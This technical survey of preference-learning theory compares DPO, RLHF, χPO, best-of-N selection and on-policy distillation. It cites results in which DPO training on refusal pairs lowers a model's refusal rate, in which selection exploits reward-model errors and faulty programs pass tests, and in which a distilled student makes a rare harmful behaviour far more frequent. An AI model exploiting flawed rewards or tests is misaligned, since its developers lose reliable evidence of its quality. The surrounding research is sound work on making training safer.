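*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares DPO with RLHF in a setting where data are unlimited and optimisation is exact, but the class of reward models or policies may be too limited.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
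| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

When reward-based training and offline DPO perform equally well, online DPO can outperform both by using fresh comparisons, but it can't always make up for a policy class that is too limited.

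A variation on the frog stories shows how DPO does worse in the second row. Suppose story C has a reward of 10 and the policy can't distinguish B from C, so training has to change both probabilities by the same factor. At β = 1, RLHF gives the pair its average reward of 3.25 and writes B or C 95% of the time. DPO learns only from people's choices. People would nearly always prefer C to A even if C's reward were 5, so the choices contain little information about the size of the reward gap. DPO learns a gap of about 1.4 between the pair and A, and writes B or C 73% of the time. The regularised objective is 2.39 for RLHF and 2.14 for DPO.

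The second row may be more common than the third for models of equal size, because the optimal policy is harder to represent than the reward. A reward model scores a finished response, while the optimal policy has to reflect at every token how good the possible continuations are, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to generate them.

DPO can also need more data than reward-based training. The paper constructs a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to be sparse has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because mixing the reward with the reference policy's probabilities destroys the sparsity.

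However, the theorem has little bearing on practical reward models. With 4,096 features, 5% of them relevant, the two errors differ by a factor of only 2.4, ignoring constants. DPO's lower bound also requires on the order of $d^2$ comparisons, here about 17 million. The efficient estimator the paper analyses has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is larger than $d/n$ at those sizes, so only the estimator with the hard search is provably better than DPO.

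The experiments are more favourable to reward models. They use GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) and treat an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when the first half of the policy was frozen, but lost when only the reward model's last block and output layer could be trained. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model recovered preferences better than DPO's implied reward as data became scarcer.

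### Responses outside the data

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to responses in the data. Suppose every comparison is between frog stories A and B, and the policy can also write a third story, C. A policy that writes A 18% of the time, B 72% and C 10% has the same loss as one that writes A 5% of the time, B 20% and C 75%, because B is four times as likely as A under both.

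Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail for this reason even under the generous assumption that the implied reward is close to the true one on average over the reference policy's responses, including the constant that comparisons can't determine. The DPO policy may still produce responses that the reference policy never produces, which makes the KL penalty infinite. If the implied reward is 0.1 too low on every response the reference policy produces, the DPO policy's probability of producing some other response is 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

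RLHF computes its KL penalty on text the policy generates, so it would heavily penalize a policy that shifted probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. DPO applies the penalty only through the responses in the data. Song and colleagues point out that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if its implied reward is right for every response, while supervised learning can at best make that reward accurate on average.

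They also prove performance guarantees for both methods. DPO falls short of the optimum by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the average squared error of the implied reward and $C$, which measures global coverage, is the largest factor by which any policy could raise any response's probability over the reference. For RLHF with rewards between −R and R, $C$ only has to cover policies within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference.

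A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage is finite, but for 100-token answers $C$ is at least $10^{470}$. The weaker condition hardly helps as stated. At β = 1 and R = 1, a policy can stay within the allowed KL divergence and still write the reference policy's rarest answer about once in 500 attempts, so $C$ is at least about $10^{467}$. The formula for the optimal policy gives a better bound for RLHF, because that policy can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{2R/\beta}$. This factor is 7.4 at β = 1, but about $2\times10^{17}$ at β = 0.05. RLHF's theoretical advantage is therefore useful only if the penalty is strong and the policy update comes close to the exact optimum.

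### When both responses become less likely

During DPO training, the preferred response often becomes less likely, along with the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss can still fall, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. Suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (2, 1), (3, 0) and (−2, 1), where the first component measures negation. If someone prefers "No" to "Never", the gradient moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (−1, 1). This lowers the negation component of the text's vector, even though both tokens express negation.

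| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | −1 | 24% |
| Never (dispreferred) | 10% | −3 | 0.4% |
| Yes | 5% | +3 | 76% |

At β = 1, the loss on this comparison falls from 0.69 to 0.13, and the model now gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed the same reversal in real models. They trained each model on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers, and averaged the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability over ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and raised those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

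For longer responses, their theory predicts more displacement when the model's internal vectors for the two responses are similar. They scored comparisons by this similarity and used the scores to select subsets of 512 from a public dataset. The higher a subset's score, the more the preferred responses' probability dropped. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the drops.

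Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model with DPO. The share of prompts it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the share fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most comparisons were between similar answers, like "No" and "Never".

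A fall in the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses isn't always a fault. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each of which the policy initially produces a third of the time. If people prefer the second response to the first, training also raises the probability of the third, which nobody compared. One possible update changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The policy has generalised correctly if the third response is the best, but training would make the same update if that response were harmful, and only feedback on it can distinguish the two cases.

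### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a small change that makes DPO cautious about such responses. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and clips the resulting gap. The extra $z$ corresponds to a second penalty, proportional to the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. Up to a constant, this is the chi-squared divergence, and it bounds how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the text the model was fitted on. The penalty is therefore large where the implied reward is unreliable, as in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of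 about 21, ignoring constants, compared with 485 million under the KL penalty alone.

In one example, the reference policy can write four responses. Half the time it writes a safe response with a reward of 0.5. Two other responses are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The fourth has a reward of 0 and takes up the remaining probability. If each rare response has a probability of 0.05%, about 13% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons contain neither, and in those cases the learner may guess wrong.

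| Policy after a wrong guess, β = 0.05 | Safe response | Bad rare response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

DPO makes every response in the data less likely here, so this is also a case of displacement.

The main theorem compares χPO with any policy $\pi$ one might hope to match. The loss relative to $\pi$ is at most of the order of

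$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

where $R$ is the largest reward, $V$ the largest gap between implied rewards, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The data need to cover only $\pi$, which theorists call single-policy coverage. For a policy that always writes frog story C, $C^\pi$ is 10. The theorem requires realizability, the Bradley–Terry model, an exact minimum, and a β suited to $\pi$.

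With $R = 1$, $V = 2$, $C^\pi = 10$, a tolerance of 0.1 and a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the formula gives about $2\times10^{16}$ comparisons, ignoring constant factors, which is still too many to collect in practice. The number grows like $e^{4R}$, so it rises steeply as the range of rewards widens. The theorem does show that the number of comparisons need not depend on the number of possible answers, which is $10^{470}$ here.

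The gap between χPO and a well-tuned DPO may be small. At β = 0.15, DPO would earn about 0.47 in the example even after the wrong guess. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works well, but for the larger values of β they prove a loss of only $\log 2/(16\log n)$, which is about 0.003 for a million comparisons.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline, with three random seeds per setting.

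| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the standard setting (first row) is within the noise. χPO mainly protects against training too long or setting β too low.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any algorithm, even with unlimited comparisons and only two candidate preference models. A self-play version of χPO has a guarantee in this case but needs broader coverage.

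### The losses that developers shipped

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes Meta made to the DPO loss. Meta excluded formatting tokens, such as headers and the token that ends a response, from the loss for both the preferred and rejected responses. Its engineers suspected that tokens common to both responses created conflicting goals, since the loss raises and lowers their probability at once. Meta also added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that raises the likelihood of the preferred response.

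Masking tokens in the loss breaks the derivation, because the formula for the optimal policy uses the probability of the whole response, including the decision to stop. Suppose that after "The frog" a model either stops or adds "leaps" and then stops, each half the time. If the longer text earns 0.5 more reward and β = 1, the optimal policy adds "leaps" 62% of the time. With the stopping token masked, the policy that minimizes the loss adds it 82% of the time, even with unlimited data. The effect on a long response could be small, and masking may help in practice. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), leaving frequent tokens out of the loss improved benchmark results for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

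The likelihood term directly counteracts displacement. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most dissimilar responses raised refusals further, so choosing better pairs helped more than changing the loss.

Some theorists had justified adding a likelihood term to DPO as a form of pessimism, but their proofs assume a convex class of reward functions, and neural networks don't form one. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, DPO with a likelihood term has no single-policy guarantee. They analyse a term computed on the reference policy's responses, while Meta's is computed on the preferred responses. Their counterexample applies to both versions because each response in the data has the same probability under both candidate policies. XPO's exploration term has the opposite sign, and its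 guarantee doesn't require convexity.

For *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 used a length-normalised loss, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. With unlimited data and full coverage, the minimum is then

$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{|y|\,(r(x,y)-c(x))/\beta}$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Length normalisation thus weakens the penalty for longer responses. Take three equally likely stories, two good ones of 100 and 200 tokens with a reward of 1 and a bad one of 100 tokens with a reward of 0. At β = 100, the policy writes the long good story 46% of the time and the short one 39%, although they are equally good. The KL-regularised optimum would treat them alike. If all responses had the same length, normalisation would only rescale β.

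Meta's repeated rounds of DPO mostly used the newest comparisons, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. Of all these changes, only the repetition keeps the derivation valid within a round. New comparisons also cover what the current model writes, but they don't remove the need for exploration, because Xie and colleagues' lower bound for small β applies to repeated rounds as well as to fixed data. Fresh samples can increase displacement, because a model that already behaves well tends to write two similar answers, as in the pairs of refusals.

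### One formula for many losses

Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO, IPO, GRPO and three other methods are special cases of one objective, which averages some function of the gap between two responses' log-ratios over all comparisons. But their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC-HF. GRPO doesn't fit the formula as written, because it trains on rewards for fresh responses instead of pairs. SimPO, a DPO variant, doesn't fit either, because it has no reference policy.

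Their survey also restates Song and colleagues' result in a stronger form. It defines partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone and says this is enough for online methods such as PPO. Song and colleagues' theorem assumes coverage of all policies near the reference policy, and they conjecture that covering the optimal policy alone would not be enough for RLHF.

A result carries over from one algorithm to another if its proof concerns the formula they share. Razin and colleagues prove their displacement results for any suitable loss that depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and they observed displacement with both IPO and DPO. Performance guarantees are less likely to carry over. χPO adds only a ratio and a clip to DPO, but DPO lacks χPO's single-policy guarantee.

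### Comparisons with PPO and with online training

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO beat PPO in early experiments, but *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* attributes this to their use of a weak reward model built from GPT-2 large. It also cites two studies from 2024 with the opposite result. Xu and colleagues found PPO stronger when the reward signal was perfect, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could outperform DPO with a good reward model. These results fit the table of cases, in which the better method depends on the quality of the reward model.

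Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training in 2024. According to Song and colleagues, Tang's group tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that training on the policy's own samples was essential.

Song and colleagues isolated one part of online training. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and the fixed comparisons but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh text from the policy, which needs no labels. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three seeds, they got these results:

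| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The smaller divergence is direct evidence that the DPO loss alone does a poor job of controlling the policy's distance from the reference. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO in earlier experiments with a similar set-up. When only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained, DPO lowered its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%.

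Meta reached a different conclusion at a much larger scale. It tried both PPO and DPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less computation and performed better, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. Meta used new comparisons in every round of DPO, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence against training on a fixed dataset.

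## Rejection sampling and on-policy distillation

Before each round of DPO, Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on the best of several sampled responses. This selection step, best-of-N, has the simplest guarantee of any deployed method because it involves no gradients, features or value estimates. On-policy distillation, which produces the final model in several 2026 recipes, needs a different kind of guarantee because the student trains on its teachers' probabilities, without a reward of its own. A proof about reward therefore applies to the student only through its teachers.

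### Best-of-N with an exact reward

Suppose a model writes an optimal response to a prompt with probability $p$. It draws N responses independently, and an exact reward picks the best. Selection fails only if none of the N is optimal, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. Since $ze^{-z}$ never exceeds $1/e$,

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-Np} \le \frac{1}{e\,Np}$$

The average of $1/p$ over prompts is the response coverage $C$, so the failure rate is at most $C/(eN)$. This is 2.7 times smaller than the bound of $C/N$ in Huang and colleagues' theory of policy optimisation. For the earlier pair of prompts, which a model answers optimally 50% and 1% of the time, the coverage is 51. With 100 responses, the $C/N$ bound is 51% and the sharper bound is 18.8%, while the actual failure rate is 18.3%. With more responses, the actual rate falls exponentially and both bounds become loose.

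The proof holds for any language model. It needs only independent samples and a reward that ranks the best response first.

Best-of-N also limits how far the policy moves. A response can be chosen only if it is sampled, so its probability grows by at most a factor of N. Many papers state that the KL divergence from the reference policy equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-N returns a given response with probability $F^N - F_-^N$, where $F$ is the reference policy's probability of producing a response that scores no higher than the given one, and $F_-$ is its probability of producing one that scores lower. For frog story B and N = 4, that is $0.9^4 - 0.6^4$, or 53%.

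| Responses drawn | Story A | Story B | Story C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 53% | 34% | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03% | 19% | 81% | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

The divergence can't exceed 2.30 here, which is the divergence of a policy that always writes story C. The formula is accurate when the model almost never writes the same response twice, as with long texts. The best possible policy at a divergence of 0.52 would get a reward of 1.26, so best-of-4 comes close to the KL-regularised optimum.

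The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling grows slowly with N, reaching at most 5.9 for 1,000 responses. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling for a million comparisons stops rising at a divergence of about 14.5, and best-of-N would need more than five million responses per prompt to reach that divergence.

### When the reward model makes mistakes

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse selection by a flawed reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its average squared error on the reference policy's responses, $R$ the largest reward, and $C$ the single-policy coverage from the analysis of χPO. If N is large enough relative to $C$, best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy by at most the order of

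$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term accounts for the risk that the samples include no good response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second accounts for the reward model's errors. Selection makes no response more than N times as likely, so the average squared error on the selected responses is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the root-mean-square error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. A matching lower bound shows that performance on some problems does degrade at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

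With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C = 10$, the bound is lowest at about 113 responses, where it is 0.80, ignoring constants. This guarantees very little, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. A second theorem gives a better bound if the comparison policy makes no response more than ten times as likely, as is true of the policy that always writes story C. It replaces the first term with an exponentially small one, which brings the bound down to 0.32 with about 30 responses.

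The paper also proposes a pessimistic alternative, which samples responses with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability rises only linearly with its score, so drawing more samples doesn't push the method further towards the reward model's errors. With a suitable β, the loss is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or 0.16 in the example, and for coverage of 16 or more no method can guarantee less than a quarter of that rate. The right β depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer doesn't know. In a test on school mathematics, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't fall.

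Verifiers can have the same problem on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a programming task once in 1,000 attempts and writes a wrong program that passes the tests just as often. The tests misjudge only 0.1% of samples, but half of the programs that pass are faulty, so drawing more samples cannot raise the success rate above 50%. The same flaw would hardly matter on a task that the model solves half the time.

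### Training on the winners

Drawing N responses to every user's question takes a lot of compute, so developers train the model to produce the best ones directly. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats rejection sampling, each time starting from the newly tuned model. It argues informally that a better model supplies better candidates for the next round. Generation and training are separate steps, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, while PPO typically needs four. Google DeepMind's ReST (2023) keeps every response that scores above a threshold and raises the threshold over successive passes.

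Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove a guarantee for one round. Their reward is the model's own log-probability for a response, but the two parts of the argument don't depend on where the scores come from, so the result should extend to any fixed reward that ranks responses exactly. Suppose the developer uses $n$ prompts and draws $N^*\log(2/\delta)$ responses to each. The share of prompts on which the tuned model fails to write an optimal response with probability above $1-\delta$ is then at most of the order of

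$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta\,n} + \frac{C}{N^*}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, $\rho$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is the response coverage. The second term is the best-of-N bound again, and the first is the error from imitating the winners. At $\delta = 1/2$, always choosing the likeliest token already produces the optimal response, provided it is unique.

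Ignoring constants, 139 responses per prompt are enough for a coverage of 10 and a target of 10% of prompts. But a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each would need 1.8 trillion prompts, because the proof counts every setting of the parameters as a separate policy. A lower bound for worst-case classes has nearly the same form, so a much better guarantee would have to use properties specific to language models.

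The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the distribution of winners, which is not always true. For example, a model that guesses the factors of a number will sometimes be right, and we can find the right guess by multiplying. But to imitate the winners in a single attempt, the model would have to factor the number, which it may not be able to do.

### What repeated rounds add

The sharpening theorem covers one round of Llama 3's response selection and supervised fine-tuning, but only if Meta's reward model ranked responses without error. The best-of-N analysis allows for errors in the reward model but covers only the selection step. Neither covers the DPO stage at the end of each round.

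If the reward stays fixed and the model imitates the winners perfectly, $T$ rounds of best-of-$N$ give the same policy as one round of best-of-$N^T$. Six rounds of best-of-20 would match a single selection from 64 million responses but require only 120 samples per prompt. Exact selection also avoids coverage collapse. In the earlier example with 102 responses, one round of best-of-8 raises the probability of the best response from 6% to 40%, because selection depends on rank and not on how often the model already writes the runner-up.

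The ideal case doesn't account for how many samples the search takes. The model can't imitate a winning response that isn't in its data, so the earlier lower bound on the number of samples still applies when the process is repeated over several rounds.

Errors in a fixed reward model also compound. If the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 on the initial model's responses and each round samples 20 responses, the error term is 0.045 after one round and 80 after six. Refitting the reward model to the newest model's responses, as Meta did, keeps the term at 0.045 in every round if each new reward model is equally accurate. Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage in resetting the reference policy when they analyzed policy gradients.

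### The distillation loss

For the last stage of training, *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the teachers, and the weight $w_i$ typically reflects that teacher's importance.

The formula doesn't specify how teachers and prompts are matched, although DeepSeek describes the student as learning from the expert relevant to each task. The matching matters because, if two teachers had equal weight on the same prompt, the minimum would be at the rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities. Suppose one teacher writes three answers 89%, 1% and 10% of the time and the other writes them 1%, 89% and 10% of the time. The student would then write the third answer most often, at 35%, although it is neither teacher's most likely answer.

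This loss uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's text, whereas supervised tuning on a teacher's text minimises the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's text. The two have the same minimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, but usually different minima if it can't. For example, if a teacher gives each of two good answers 49.5% of the time and a muddled mixture of them 1% of the time, a small student can either concentrate on one answer or cover both and often muddle them.

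| Student | First answer | Second answer | Muddle | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrates | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Covers both | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL is lower for the first student, which gives a good answer 99% of the time but has nearly stopped producing one of the good answers, while forward KL is lower for the second, which gives a muddled answer a third of the time.

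### One sampled token or the whole vocabulary

The loss requires a sum over the vocabulary at every position. A cheaper method looks only at the token $y_t$ that the student sampled and treats

$$\log\frac{\pi_E(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}$$

as its advantage in a policy gradient update. Developers can then reuse their reinforcement learning software. For a fixed text so far, the average update is exactly right, but single updates are noisy.

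For example, suppose the student gives "frog" a probability of 99% and "toad" 1%, while the teacher gives "frog" 90% and "toad" 10%. The exact gradient raises the score of "toad" by 0.024 per unit of learning rate. The one-token estimate raises it by 0.001 when the student samples "frog" and by 2.28 when it samples "toad". The estimate equals the exact gradient on average, but its standard deviation is nearly ten times that average.

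DeepSeek reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the full distributions. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and storing every teacher's scores would take too much space. Instead, it stores the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recomputes the scores during training. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in a processor's memory at a time.

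An intermediate option is to compare only the $k$ likeliest tokens, after rescaling both distributions to sum to one over that set. This introduces a bias. With $k = 1$, both rescaled distributions give the same token 100%, so the loss is zero however much the teacher and student differ. In *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026) remove the bias by computing the top tokens' contribution exactly and adding the one-token estimate whenever the sampled token lies outside the set. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which averaged 47.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, into two smaller students.

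| Method | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| One sampled token | 40.7% | 24.2% |
| Top 16 tokens, rescaled | 40.7% | 24.8% |
| Top 16 tokens with correction | 45.1% | 28.9% |

The noisy method and the biased one did about equally well, and the method that reduces both noise and bias did clearly better. The experiment supports DeepSeek's concern about noise, but it doesn't show how much comparing the full vocabulary would add, because Meng and colleagues considered that too computationally demanding to test.

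*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot used the sampled-token reward for Kimi K3 and clipped it for stability. Clipping reduces noise but loses exactness on the tokens where teacher and student disagree most, which carry much of the signal. In the paper's runs, which used a related one-token loss, the 10% of tokens with the largest disagreement accounted for 75% of the summed gradient sizes.

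"Unbiased" has a narrow meaning in these results because they hold the text so far fixed, whereas an early token also affects how well the student will match its teacher later. Suppose student and teacher both start a story with "frog" or "toad" half the time. After "frog" they agree completely, and after "toad" the student's continuation has a divergence of 1 from the teacher's. The token-by-token gradient does not change the probabilities of the first word. To minimise the divergence over the whole story, the student should reduce "toad" to 27% for as long as the divergence after it remains 1. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes methods that credit a token only with its own log-ratio from methods that also credit it with the log-ratios that follow. The latter target the divergence over the whole response, but they add up the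 noise of many tokens.

### Why distillation can stall or degenerate

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The students improved a lot with teachers of the same size that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, but barely improved with bigger teachers that had higher benchmark scores.

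Hong and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the squared length of the average gradient into three factors. The first is the size of the disagreement between teacher and student, and the second is how strongly the student's parameters respond to the changes implied by the teacher's probabilities. The third is coherence, which is low if the gradients from different positions cancel, so a large disagreement can produce very little learning. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) have the same length, but their average has only a tenth of the squared length of either.

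Training can also make the student worse, because an update that improves its agreement with the teacher at one position changes its predictions elsewhere through the shared parameters. If the student then starts lines of reasoning that it can't complete, its next batch consists of text on which the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. Theorems that assume a fixed distribution of text don't account for this feedback. In experiments with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, supervised tuning on the teacher's own text before distillation helped, even when that tuning alone had barely raised accuracy.

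Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* that distillation left 51.6% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged at BF16 precision, compared with 8.1% for supervised tuning and 77.2% for reinforcement learning. Restricting the updates to 16 directions per weight matrix, found early in training, hurt supervised tuning but not distillation. Theorems about linear policies still don't apply to distillation, because the features change despite the simpler updates.

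### From the teacher's reward to the student's

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a teacher earns a high expected reward. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event differs between two policies by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, it follows that

$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})}$$

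where $J$ is the expected reward without a penalty and the divergence is for whole responses, averaged over prompts. It equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences along the student's own text. That is the quantity full-vocabulary distillation measures, so a developer can check it directly.

For long responses, the bound is useful only if the divergence per token is very small. A divergence of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, so the loss is at most 22% of $R$. Over 10,000 tokens, the limit rises to 71%. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% over 10,000 tokens, the divergence must be at most 0.000002 per token.

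When the teacher is very reliable, pass-or-fail rewards allow a tighter bound on the student's pass rate than Pinsker's inequality gives. For example, if the teacher passes 99% of the time and the total divergence is 0.1, the student must pass at least 92% of the time, whereas Pinsker's inequality guarantees only 77%.

If the teacher is the optimum of a KL-regularised objective, the identity behind that optimum implies that the student's shortfall on the same objective is exactly β times its divergence from the teacher. The identity doesn't directly apply to specialists trained with GRPO, because they stop short of their optimum and GRPO's divisions change the objective.

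Tools add no difficulty here, unlike in the theorems that rely on the formula for the optimal policy. If a web search returns pages from the same distribution to both models after the same actions, the page probabilities cancel in the divergence, and only the tokens that the models write contribute.

A small KL divergence between student and teacher does not preserve guarantees about rare behaviour. If a teacher does something harmful once in a million responses, a student can do it once in a hundred with a divergence of only 0.08. The expected reward changes by at most 1% of its range, but the harmful behaviour is 10,000 times as frequent. A small divergence doesn't preserve response coverage either. A student can drop a correct answer that its teacher writes 10% of the time with a divergence of only 0.105. If that was the only correct answer, the student's coverage on the prompt becomes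 infinite, and best-of-N can no longer find it.

A measured error in the reward model needs a stronger condition too. Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N uses an inequality that, applied here, reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}|\text{error}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}\Big]\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}\big[\text{error}^2\big]}$$

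The average ratio can be large even when the average of its logarithm, the KL divergence, is small. In the example of the rare harmful behaviour, the average ratio is about 101, so the reward model's average error on the student's text can be about ten times its root-mean-square error on the teacher's text.

### Prompts outside the distillation data

The reward bound holds for the prompts over which the developer averages the divergence. The average can be 0.02 even if the divergence is 2 on 1% of the prompts, and the bound guarantees nothing on those prompts. Only experiments can show how well the distilled model does on kinds of prompts that are missing from the distillation data.

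*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with a small model trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems. The teacher and student started from the same base model, and the teacher was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The student acquired 93 to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length, but 76 to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

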